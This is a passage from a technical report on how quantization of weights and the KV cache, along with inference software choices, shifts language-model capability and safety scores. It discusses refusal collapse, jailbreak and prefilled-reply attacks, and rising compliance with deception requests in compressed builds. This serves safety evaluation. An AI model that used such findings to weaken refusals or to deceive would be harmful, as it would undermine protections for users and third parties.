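|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| 4-bit, plain rounding | 61.2 | 75.6 |
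| 4-bit GPTQ | 71.6 | 74.6 |
| 4-bit AWQ | 73.2 | 74.1 |
| 3-bit GPTQ | 67.1 | 74.7 |
| 3-bit AWQ | 45.7 | 68.4 |

Each average comes from only 530 questions, 30 of them from the AIME mathematics contest. By a rough calculation that treats the runs as independent, two averages must differ by about 5 points before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Plain 4-bit rounding clearly lowered the smaller model's average, and 3-bit AWQ lowered both models' averages. The other 4-bit results, including the apparent improvements, are indistinguishable from the 16-bit ones.

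No quantization method preserves scores on every model. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) reports that AWQ cut Gemma3-27B's scores by around 20%, although GPTQ generally did little harm in the same experiments.

Two builds of the same model can score differently even when they use the same quantization method and number of bits. GPTQ and AWQ both need calibration text, which they run through the model to find which rounding errors matter most. Lian and colleagues made 3-bit GPTQ builds of Qwen3-4B with different calibration samples. The build calibrated on Wikipedia text scored 28%, and the one calibrated on worked mathematics scored 65%. Providers rarely publish such details, so a label like "INT4" is a poor guide to how much of its ability a model has kept.

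### Harder tasks lose more

Quantization lowers scores more on tasks that the model has to work through in many steps. Kurt (2026) tested llama.cpp's quantized builds of Llama-3.1-8B in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*. The smallest 3-bit build lost 9.3 points on GSM8K, which consists of school math problems, but only 0.6 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely ending to a short passage. The largest build labeled 3-bit lost 3.6 points on GSM8K.

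Lian and colleagues found the same pattern in agent tasks. On a test of multi-turn tool use, Qwen3-4B scored 52.1% at 16 bits, 50.9% with 4-bit GPTQ and 31.4% with 3-bit GPTQ. The larger Qwen3-30B scored 55.9%, 54.1% and 47.3% at the same three settings.

One reason is that a long answer has more points where two or more tokens are almost equally likely than a short multiple-choice answer does. Lotfi and colleagues ran a 16-bit model and its 3-bit copy over identical text and compared their probabilities for each next token. The probabilities differed most where the 16-bit model was least certain (the rank correlation was 0.92). They were largely the same for mathematical symbols but diverged on words that open a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".

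### Which differences exceed the noise?

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one AWQ build of Qwen3-14B against the 16-bit model on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | BF16 | 4-bit AWQ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 1,000 | 76.90 | 76.20 | −0.70 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1,319 | 94.31 | 94.92 | +0.61 |
| HumanEval (code) | 164 | 87.80 | 84.76 | −3.04 |

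These results are too noisy to show that AWQ damages code but spares knowledge and mathematics. The HumanEval drop is a net loss of five problems. The evidence for a real drop would be strongest if the 4-bit build failed five extra problems and solved no new ones, but even then an exact test would give p = 0.06, which misses the usual 5% threshold. The other two changes are also well within the noise. When Verma repeated the comparison on Mistral-7B, the AWQ build scored higher on all three benchmarks, by 4.9, 2.6 and 3.0 points, and Verma treats those gains as noise too.

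*Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (Yemets, Yaroshevych et al., 2026) reports 95% confidence intervals for a range of llama.cpp builds of LFM2.5-8B. The intervals are ±0.8 points for each MMLU score and ±5.6 points for each score on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Build | MMLU | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 55.9 | 55.7 |
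| Q8_0 | 55.7 | 58.3 |
| Q6_K | 56.0 | 60.7 |
| Q5_K_M | 55.6 | 55.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 54.2 | 55.0 |
| Q4_0 | 54.0 | 53.3 |

The difference between two independent scores is about 1.4 times as noisy as either score, so a difference should exceed roughly 1.1 points on MMLU or 7.9 on IFBench to count as real. Only the two 4-bit builds differ by that much, losing 1.7 and 1.9 points on MMLU. The 6-bit build's 5-point gain on IFBench is below the threshold, so choosing a build by its IFBench score would mostly reflect luck.

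This threshold is cautious, because all the builds answered the same questions and a question-by-question comparison would detect smaller changes. Even so, some of the drops on IFBench are well above it. Yemets and colleagues also tried QuaRot, a method that mixes the weights together before rounding so that no single large weight dominates. Four QuaRot builds scored 9.7 to 12.1 points lower on IFBench than a 16-bit copy run in the same software. They scored about as well as other 4-bit builds on MMLU, so testing only on MMLU would not have revealed the drop.

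### Flat averages, changed answers

An average can stay still while the answers beneath it move. *HiFA4* (2026) gives the arithmetic:

change in accuracy = (wrong answers that became right − right answers that became wrong) / number of questions

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports that quantizing a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B to 4 bits changed some of its judgments about which of two responses was better. Of 2,985 judgments, 60 went from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore fell by only 0.03 percentage points, although 4% of the judgments changed. This churn was smaller in larger models. With the same 4-bit format, it was 6.8% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 1.2% for one with 8 billion.

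The 8-bit builds in *Chinese Decision* also gave different answers, even though their accuracy was stable. In each model, between 948 and 1,240 decisions changed from right to wrong, and a similar number changed from wrong to right. That is under 1% of the total, and in a control experiment, changing only the software altered about as many predictions as changing only the precision.

*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) summarizes research finding that quantization mostly changes answers to questions the model was already unsure of. If a model is almost evenly divided between options B and C, a slight disturbance can switch its answer in either direction, and neither answer is much evidence of what it knows. The share of answers that change is therefore not a measure of how much capability the model lost.

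Churn still matters when only averages are compared, because it adds noise. If changes are independent and equally likely in either direction, the typical net change is the square root of the number of changed answers. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, 4% churn changes about 8 answers, for a typical net change of 2.8 questions, or 1.4 points. That is enough to reverse a one-point lead between two models even if quantization made neither less capable. On the reward models' 2,985 questions, the same churn typically moves the average by less than 0.4 points. Using more questions reduces this noise, but rerunning one build on the same questions does not.

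Churn in individual answers matters more to someone who relies on particular answers or on scores for small subsets of a test. *Chinese Decision* reports that one 8-bit model answered 28 more of 4,300 legal questions correctly than its 16-bit source, and warns against reading such shifts as changes in capability.

### When the 16-bit copy is the odd one out

All the comparisons so far treat the 16-bit score as correct and any departure from it as an error. In Jia's *HindsightBench* (2026), the 4-bit and 8-bit copies of a model agreed with each other but not with the 16-bit copy.

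Jia tests whether a model asked to reason from a past date uses its memory of what happened next. Each prompt gives US economic data for one month and asks for eight investment hypotheses, each with a direction. Jia subtracts the share of pessimistic hypotheses in 36 calm months from the share in 11 crisis months, such as those of late 2008. Some prompts state the date and others hide it. If the model is much more pessimistic about the crisis months only when the prompt states the date, the date is leading it to recall the crisis. The measured effect is the gap between crisis and calm months with the date minus the same gap without it.

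For Qwen3.6-27B, Jia repeated the test at three precisions.

| Build | Effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| FP8, the reference | +19.3 | 10.8 to 28.5 |
| 4-bit AWQ | +17.2 | 6.6 to 28.0 |
| BF16 | +5.6 | −2.3 to 13.4 |

Jia decided in advance that two builds agree if each one's interval contains the other's estimate. The 4-bit build met this criterion, but the 16-bit (BF16) build did not, even after Jia ran the full test on it twice and pooled the results. An evaluator using the FP8 build would conclude that the model uses hindsight, while one using the BF16 build would find no clear evidence of it.

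Most of the disagreement came from the prompts without dates. On those prompts, the gap between crisis and calm months was −3.5 points for the FP8 copy and +6.6 for the BF16 copy, with an interval of 0.1 to 12.9 for the latter. Jia calls this boundary evidence because the interval barely excludes zero and the two runs differed considerably.

That caution is right. If the runs were independent, the 13.7-point difference between FP8 and BF16 would be about 2.3 standard errors, which chance produces roughly once in forty tries. Jia also checked other measures, which makes a chance difference on one of them more likely. Two of the others, including the date at which the model's knowledge appears to end, were stable at all three precisions. The difference between the 4-bit and 16-bit copies is not statistically significant. The test shows that an evaluator cannot assume a build with more bits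 will be closer to the reference, particularly for a measure built from differences between differences, where noise accumulates. It doesn't show that any of the three precisions distorts this model.

### "Full precision" is not one baseline

Many current models have no 16-bit original, so the term "full precision" can be misleading. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs its own reference copies of open-weight models at the highest precision recommended for each, and its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists the settings. Most of these models are mixtures of experts, which contain many specialized sub-networks and use only a few for each token.

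| Model | Experts | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | MXFP4 | BF16 |
| Kimi K3 | MXFP4 | BF16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | MXFP4 | FP8 |
| GLM-5.3 | FP8 | FP8 |
| Muse Spark Open | BF16 | BF16 |

Testing both gpt-oss-120b and Muse Spark Open at 4 bits may shift their scores unequally. gpt-oss-120b was released at 4 bits, so it runs as its developer released it, while Muse Spark Open was released at 16 bits and has been compressed in a way its developer did not plan for. Expanding gpt-oss-120b to 16 bits would not fix this, because it cannot restore detail that the released weights never contained. Testing each model at its released precision can therefore mean comparing a 4-bit copy with a 16-bit one.

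Native 4-bit weights differ from weights rounded after training because the developer simulates the rounding while the model is still learning, so the model can adapt to it. This is called quantization-aware training. Lian and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-4B at 3 bits. The trained build scored 68%, compared with 73% at 16 bits and 65% for the 3-bit GPTQ build calibrated on worked mathematics.

### Longer answers and output limits

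Quantized reasoning models often write more before they answer. Lian and colleagues measured reasoning length and accuracy on the same benchmarks. Qwen3-30B wrote 4% more tokens with 4-bit GPTQ and 43% more with plain 4-bit rounding, although neither version lost accuracy. At 3 bits, the increase was 19% to 60% for Qwen3-30B and 25% to 292% for Qwen3-4B.

Much of the extra reasoning that a quantized model writes is wasted. Lotfi and colleagues examined the mistakes of their 1.5-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems. At 16 bits it made 72 errors, including 19 where it had found the right answer and then abandoned it. With 3-bit AWQ it made 265 errors, including 139 where it had abandoned the right answer, and its average reasoning grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400.

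Those experiments ran on the researchers' own machines, and there is less evidence about commercial endpoints. In *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, the blogger collectgarbage sent 30 hard math problems, three times each, to three endpoints for GLM 5.2, which its developer released in FP8. The two FP4 endpoints produced about 6% and 7% more output than the developer's own endpoint, though the interval for the 7% increase touched zero. As a check, the blogger ran the same test on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model trained for FP4, and its FP4 endpoints showed no clear increase.

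Five of the 180 answers from the GLM FP4 endpoints reached the 65,536-token limit without a result, compared with none of the 90 from the developer's endpoint. The difference was not statistically significant. The blogger had also chosen problems that the developer's endpoint had already solved, which favors that endpoint. During the selection, it reached the limit on 4 of 45 candidate problems. The companies' software may also differ, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of precision. The modest lengthening is plausible given the laboratory results, but this test does not establish that FP4 endpoints reach the limit without a result more often.

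When a quantized model merely takes longer to reach its answer, a tight output limit can turn a small increase in length into a large drop in score. Verma's tests of Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, all at one precision, show how much the limit can matter. With a limit of 256 tokens, 59% of answers were cut off and the model scored 51.6%. With 512 tokens, 3% were cut off and it scored 92.0%. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 changed only 7 of 1,319 answers. If a quantized model's answers are 10% longer than a rival's, a limit near the typical answer length will penalize it for verbosity as well as for any lost ability. A generous limit removes the verbosity penalty.

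Raising the token limit does not help a build stuck in a loop, because it will keep generating until it reaches the new limit. The evaluator should count these failures against the build. Reporting the share of answers that hit the limit helps reveal both loops and limits that are too low. The evaluator should count tokens from the returned text rather than rely on the endpoint's figures. In collectgarbage's test, three third-party endpoints underreported reasoning tokens by 32% to 43%.

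## Does quantization change safety scores in the same way?

Quantization can affect safety scores differently from capability scores, so an evaluator can't infer the change in safety from the capability score. An 8-bit build usually refuses about as many harmful requests as the 16-bit original. At 4 bits, most models lose a point or two of capability, but some builds' refusal rates fall by more than 60 percentage points. A few builds comply with harmful requests less often than the original, and many show no measurable change in safety.

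Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, writes that developers usually evaluate a model at full precision and apply the result to the compressed build, and that hardly any repeat the tests on the build people use.

### Refusal can collapse while quality holds

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested the assumption behind that practice. Kadadekar ran the same quality and safety tests on 51 combinations of model and format: six models of up to about 7 billion parameters at their baseline precision, 34 llama.cpp builds at 2 to 8 bits, and 11 AWQ or GPTQ builds at 4 bits. The quality measures were BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which compare a model's text with a reference text, and a coherence score. The safety tests covered refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias.

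Kadadekar then looked for builds whose quality had improved or dropped by no more than 2 points while refusal had fallen by at least 10. Nine builds met both conditions, including seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds.

| Model | Build | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
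| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Anyone who tested safety only on the builds that looked damaged would have approved all nine.

The Q4_K_M builds did much better than the AWQ and GPTQ builds, although all three formats are nominally 4-bit. The refusal rate, as labeled by a judge model, moved by at most 2.73 points in any Q4_K_M build, while the largest changes were 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds after the full set of safety checks.

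The study measures quality by resemblance to a reference text, not by accuracy on a benchmark such as MMLU. Compression is unlikely to have made a one-billion-parameter model better, so its 8-point gain in BERTScore probably reflects a change in how it writes. The study is strong evidence that text-quality scores don't reveal drops in refusals, but weaker evidence that the same is true of accuracy benchmarks.

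### Separating a shift from churn

A 60-point drop is clear without statistics, but smaller changes are harder to interpret because refusals are unstable even when the weights stay the same. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts drew a refusal in some runs and compliance in others.

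Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, used 8-bit copies of the models as a control. Three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters answered the same prompts at 16, 8 and 4 bits, with greedy decoding. The 8-bit copies assigned almost exactly the same probabilities to a reference text as the 16-bit originals did, so any change in their safety labels shows how much a nearly harmless disturbance can affect those labels.

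In one test, Kaya gave the models 562 harmful requests along with the opening words of a compliant reply, to see whether they would continue it. In the other, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts and began their own replies.

In the supplied-opening test, the 8-bit copies received a different label from the originals on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, depending on the model. These changes largely canceled out, so the overall rates moved by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, and every interval included zero. A few flipped refusals therefore don't show that a build has become less safe.

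The 4-bit copies did shift, but in opposite directions. The table gives the change in the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled.

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening supplied | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Model begins its own reply | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 were statistically significant after Kaya corrected for the number of tests. Llama complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. It switched from complying to not complying on 54 prompts and the other way on 13. The net change was 41 prompts, compared with a typical net change of about 8 if each of the 67 changes were equally likely to go either way.

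The 4-bit build of Llama also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not simply become safer. Its refusals of ordinary harmless requests barely changed. This result is exploratory, but it suggests that the build reacts more to a style of writing than to harm.

### The particular rounding error matters

A 4-bit build's safety score might shift because the model's refusals are so sensitive that any weight change as large as the one from quantization would push them the same way. The shift might instead depend on exactly which weights moved up and which moved down.

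To tell these explanations apart, Kaya built models with artificial rounding errors. One, the mirror, reversed the sign of every real error. Three others shuffled the real errors within each block of 64 weights, and three replaced them with random noise of matching size. The example below applies these changes to the four weights rounded by hand earlier.

| Original weight | Real rounding | Mirror | One possible shuffle | Half the real error |
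|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.7500 | 0.6500 | 0.6800 | 0.7250 |
| −0.33 | −0.3750 | −0.2850 | −0.2800 | −0.3525 |
| 0.09 | 0.0625 | 0.1175 | 0.0450 | 0.0763 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.0400 | −0.0075 | 0.0100 |

The real, mirrored and shuffled columns contain errors of the same sizes, but the models built from them shifted differently, so error size is not all that matters.

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, own reply |
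|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of the six shuffled and random builds | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The shuffled and random errors had average effects close to zero, and the mirrored error shifted each model in the opposite direction from the real one. Neither mirrored result is significantly different from zero, but each differs clearly from the result for the real error. Kaya also scaled the real error to half and twice its size, and the shift grew roughly in proportion. At half size, Llama's compliance with jailbreak prompts was already 5.8 points lower, although its predictions on ordinary text had hardly changed, so a standard quality check would probably have missed the shift.

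Six random builds is a small sample, and Llama's results were inconsistent. Its three shuffled builds shifted by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points, about half the real shift on average, while the three with random noise shifted slightly or clearly the other way. Some of Llama's shift may therefore come from features of the error that survive shuffling. The experiment still rules out the idea that any 4-bit rounding will push a given model in the same direction.

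Other quantization methods gave different results. AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's (+1.0). Llama.cpp's Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly, even though it uses 5.00 bits per weight on these models, the same as another Qwen build that shifted by +4.1 points. An evaluator therefore cannot use a Q4_K_M result or the bit count to predict how an AWQ build will behave.

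### Refusal, deception and obedience move separately

So far "safety" has mostly meant refusal, but evaluators usually care about several behaviors. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 300 prompts from each of four benchmarks. InFoBench checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, and WildChat contains ordinary requests from real users. DeceptionBench measures how often a model goes along with requests to deceive, and SORRY-Bench measures how often it fulfills harmful requests.

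| Build | Follows instructions | Handles ordinary requests | Goes along with deception | Fulfills harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 83.3 | 66.0 | 42.7 | 14.7 |
| INT8 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 47.0 | 13.3 |
| AWQ | 77.7 | 62.3 | 45.3 | 11.0 |
| INT4 | 82.3 | 57.7 | 53.7 | 19.0 |

A change in one score doesn't reliably predict changes in the others. The INT4 build followed explicit instructions almost as well as the original but went along with deception 11 points more often. The AWQ build had the largest drop in instruction following but fulfilled slightly fewer harmful requests.

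With 300 prompts per benchmark, though, two scores near 50% must differ by about 8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The 11-point rise in deception exceeds that threshold, the 8.3-point fall on ordinary requests barely does, and neither change in the last column is large enough to distinguish from chance. The table also contains twelve comparisons, so one or two could look significant by chance. The deception test is worth repeating before anyone relies on the size of the rise.

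### Compressing the cache instead of the weights

Providers can also compress the key-value cache. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) kept the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the cache in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows the share of 520 harmful requests that each of six of these models refused.

| Model | 16-bit cache | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
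|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.0 | 99.0 | 10.0 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 96.9 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 55.8 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8 | 94.2 | 91.9 | 47.7 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1 | 92.9 | 94.4 | 96.3 | 40.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1 | 63.3 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 17.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 98.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 1.5 |

At 8 bits, none of the eleven models' safety scores changed by more than 0.6 points. At 2 bits, all of the models refused fewer than half of the requests. Between those levels, the bit width at which scores collapsed varied by model.

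A quality check would catch the collapse at 2 bits. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose about tenfold or more in every model. A check would also catch Qwen-2.5-7B's collapse at 4 bits, where perplexity rose from 6.5 to about 45,000.

Xu and colleagues present Mistral-7B as the clearest hidden failure. With a 4-bit cache, its perplexity rose by only 3%, yet it complied with 15.2% of the requests it had refused at 16 bits. However, the table shows that its overall refusal rate fell by only 1.2 points. Of 328 original refusals, about 50 became compliance, so about 44 other requests must have gone from compliance to refusal. Far more requests switched than at 8 bits, but the switches in each direction nearly cancelled out. The 50 lost refusals matter to someone who depends on a particular one, but a comparison of overall refusal rates would barely change.

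Quantizing the cache to 8 bits can still weaken refusals, depending on the number format. vLLM can store the cache in FP8, which leaves fewer bits for digits than evenly spaced 8-bit rounding. In Qwen-2.5-7B, FP8 with two bits for digits turned 30.3% of refusals into compliance and FP8 with three turned 7.1%, compared with 0.2% for the evenly spaced 8-bit rounding in the main experiment. The method also matters at 4 bits. Qwen-2.5-7B's refusal rate was 85.8% with KIVI, a quantizer that gives each channel of the cache's keys its own scale, and 10.0% with one scale per token.

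These results also show that a serving condition can change how models rank even when it is the same for all of them. On the benchmark HarmBench, Qwen-2.5-72B refused 66.9% of harmful requests and Llama-3.1-8B refused 65.3%. With a 3-bit cache, Qwen refused 61.2% and Llama refused 76.6%, so Llama appears safer by 15 points.

### When the judge misreads the answer

Quantization can make it harder to judge whether a reply complies with a harmful request. Agnihotri and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen3-1.7B appeared to fulfill 56.7% of harmful requests at 16 bits and 77.6% at INT4. Over the same change, the share of incoherent replies, full of repeated phrases, rose from 3% to 42%. The judge may well have counted many of these as fulfilled because they did not refuse. The INT4 build's score on a coding benchmark also fell, from 41.5% to 9.2%, so the damage was general.

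Cut-off replies cause a different problem because they are hard to label consistently. Kaya limited replies to 128 tokens, and 85% of those from the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B in the supplied-opening test reached the limit. Many started with something like a refusal, began to comply and then stopped. The judge model tended to label a reply harmful only if it contained the harmful content, while Kaya, labeling by hand, also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. The share of the model's replies labeled harmful was 21.1% by the judge's labels and 38.3% by the human labels. The 4-bit build's shift toward harm was 6.2 points by the judge's labels and 19.4 points by the human labels, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4 for the latter.

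Kappa between the human and judge labels was 0.50, 0.60 and 0.52 for the three models. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The human labels also have weaknesses, since Kaya was the only annotator.

Agreement is better when replies are clear-cut. In the cache study, two people labeled 200 replies without knowing which model or precision had produced them, and the judge matched their final labels on 94%. Replacing the judge's labels with theirs changed the share of lost refusals by at most 2 points. Kadadekar had a second judge model relabel 11,470 replies. It agreed with the first on 89.9%, and all nine builds in the earlier table kept their classifications. A search for refusal phrases was much less reliable. For one Mistral-7B build, its refusal rate differed from the judge's by 65 points.

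A judge that makes the same mistakes on both builds can still distort the shift. If it catches only half of the harmful replies, a true rise of 10 points will look like 5. A judge that makes different mistakes on the two builds can show a shift when there is none. If 40% of the replies from each build are harmful, and the judge catches 60% of the original's but only 50% of the quantized build's because more of them are cut off, the scores will be 24% and 20%. The quantized build will appear safer although it gives harmful replies just as often. In psychometric terms, the judge is part of the test, and it is not invariant across the two builds.

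### Why audits disagree

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion than Kadadekar did. They tested nine models at 16 bits, 8 bits (GPTQ) and 4 bits (AWQ), at up to six temperatures. Six judge models labelled about 322,000 replies. At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, where it rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

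Both studies used 4-bit AWQ, so the choice of method does not explain why they disagree. The choice of models probably explains part of the disagreement. SmolLM3-3B had the weakest defenses to begin with, and the largest losses in Kadadekar's study were in Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-2, two of its smaller models. An average over a set of models therefore depends heavily on how many weak models it includes. Individual builds may also differ, since Kaya's results suggest that two auditors can get different answers from two 4-bit copies of the same model.

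The text used to make a quantized build can affect safety scores even more. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods that fine-tune the model on a small dataset while quantizing it. With harmless examples, the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B at 4 bits was between 17% and 42%, depending on the method, compared with 0.3% before quantization. With a dataset built from harmful material, the rate was at least 71%. Scores for general usefulness fell much less. Some of this damage comes from the fine-tuning rather than the rounding, but the finished build includes the effects of both.

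The effect of quantization on safety scores also depends on the prompts. Llama's 10-point drop in Kaya's study disappeared when the researcher supplied the opening of the reply to the same jailbreak prompts. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, tested safety in English, Korean and Arabic, and found that quantization did the most damage outside English. They also describe earlier work in which quantized models resisted attacks developed on other models better than the originals did, but were more vulnerable to attacks aimed at them directly. An audit that used only one of these kinds of attack would have found that quantization helps or hurts depending on which kind it used.

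Some disagreements come from missing controls. Chen and colleagues tested AWQ with different sampling settings from the other methods, and those settings make models easier to attack. Llama-2-7B's attack success rate was 0.3% at baseline, 29.8% at 16 bits with the changed settings, and 42.4% with those settings and 4-bit AWQ. The sampling settings therefore added 29.5 percentage points, and quantization added 12.6. Prasad and Pal likewise found that raising the temperature made the decisions of vulnerable models much less stable, even when their average attack success rate changed only modestly.

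Reporting churn in only one direction also causes confusion. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) reports that 4-bit quantization raised perplexity by less than 3%, while new biases appeared on 2.5% to 5.6% of test items. Like the 15.2% of refusals that Mistral-7B lost, this figure counts only changes for the worse, so it doesn't measure the net change in bias. The audits also used different inference engines, and a change of engine alone can change refusals.

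### Why a capability score cannot stand in for a safety score

Invariance is a property of one test across one change of condition. An evaluator who shows that GPQA scores are the same at 16 bits and 4 bits has learned something about GPQA at those two precisions. The linear model from earlier shows why this does not carry over to refusal. Suppose that a model has an ability w and a separate tendency to refuse harmful requests, r:

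capability score = τ₁ + λ₁w + δ₁

refusal rate = τ₂ + λ₂r + δ₂

Rounding the weights changes the model itself, so it can change w by some amount Δw and r by some amount Δr. Apart from luck, the two scores then shift by

capability shift = λ₁Δw

refusal shift = λ₂Δr

Δr does not appear in the capability shift, so if the capability score does not change, the evaluator can conclude that Δw is small, but Δr could still have any value. A real capability test may depend slightly on r, because a model can refuse a harmless chemistry question, but such refusals are usually too rare to make the score a useful measure of safety.

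The capability score would still be useful if Δr reliably rose and fell with Δw. Kadadekar tested this by calculating the correlation between each quality measure and each safety measure, 36 pairs in all, within each model across its builds. In every pair, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others, so no rule of the form "if quality drops by this much, expect refusal to drop by that much" would have worked for all six models.

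Kaya's results show a similar pattern. Of the usable 4-bit formats tested on Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4 degraded the model's predictions on ordinary text the most, but it did not shift the score on the supplied-opening test. Among the three models, Llama-3.2-3B's predictions suffered least from the default 4-bit rounding, but its score shifted the most.

One likely reason is that refusal depends on a small part of what a model does. According to research that both Kaya and Xu et al. build on, the first few tokens of a reply largely settle whether the model will refuse, and a single direction in its activations controls much of that decision. Ordinary accuracy depends on many more tokens and directions, so a change that is small on average may still be large in the tokens and direction that control refusal. This explanation is incomplete, however. Kadadekar found the refusal direction almost unchanged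 in every quantized build examined, including those that had stopped refusing. Kaya found that in some builds the activations shifted along that direction but the model's behavior did not change.

A failed capability test is more informative about safety than a passed one. A build that can no longer write coherent text has probably also lost its ability to recognize harmful requests, as happened with the 2-bit caches. A good score rules out only that general damage, not changes specific to safety.

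### Small models, older models

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Kadadekar tested nothing above the 7-billion-parameter class, Kaya tested nothing above 4 billion, and Agnihotri and colleagues used models of 1.7 and 4 billion. The cache study tested models of up to 72 billion parameters, but they are older models, including Qwen-2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Ferrara's tests include newer models, such as Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, but they measure social bias, not refusal.

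Some evidence suggests that larger models keep their safety behavior better under quantization. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-72B kept its refusal rate while Qwen-2.5-7B lost nearly all of its refusals, and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small lost none while Mistral-7B lost 15.2%. Refusal rates for both larger models still collapsed at 2 bits. An earlier audit that Al Hakim and colleagues review also found larger models more consistent across quantization methods.

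Frontier systems differ from small models in ways that could make refusal losses larger or smaller. Many write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives them more chances to recognize a harmful request but also more tokens for rounding errors to disturb. Some, like gpt-oss, went through the later stages of training at 4 bits, so their developers' safety tests may already apply to the compressed model. It is an open question whether the refusal losses found in small models also occur in frontier systems, and a good capability score after compression does not rule them out.

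## Can the inference software alone change a score?

Different inference engines can produce different scores even when they run the same weights at the same precision with the same prompts. The biggest gaps come mostly from default settings that an evaluator can find and fix. After that, engines still give different answers to some questions, but their average scores usually differ by less than a point on a long test and by a few points on a short one.

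### Five engines and one reference

Pape and colleagues ran five models on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, and compared the scores with a reference run on Hugging Face's transformers library. They kept all weights in FP16, decoded greedily and sent one request at a time to the same type of GPU. They applied each model's chat template themselves to keep the engines from formatting prompts differently. The benchmarks were GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, the coding test LiveCodeBench and a revised version of SimpleQA.

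For each model and benchmark, the spread is the highest of the six scores minus the lowest. Seven of the 20 spreads exceed 5 points, and Ollama has the lowest score in six of those. The last column excludes Ollama.

| Model | Benchmark | Spread, all engines | Spread without Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | GSM8K | 16.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 10.2 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | GPQA | 8.6 | 4.6 |
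| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | LiveCodeBench | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | LiveCodeBench | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | GPQA | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LiveCodeBench | 5.1 | 0.6 |

Without Ollama, the largest spread is 5.3 points on GPQA, or about ten of its 198 questions. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions, four of the five models stay within 0.7 points.

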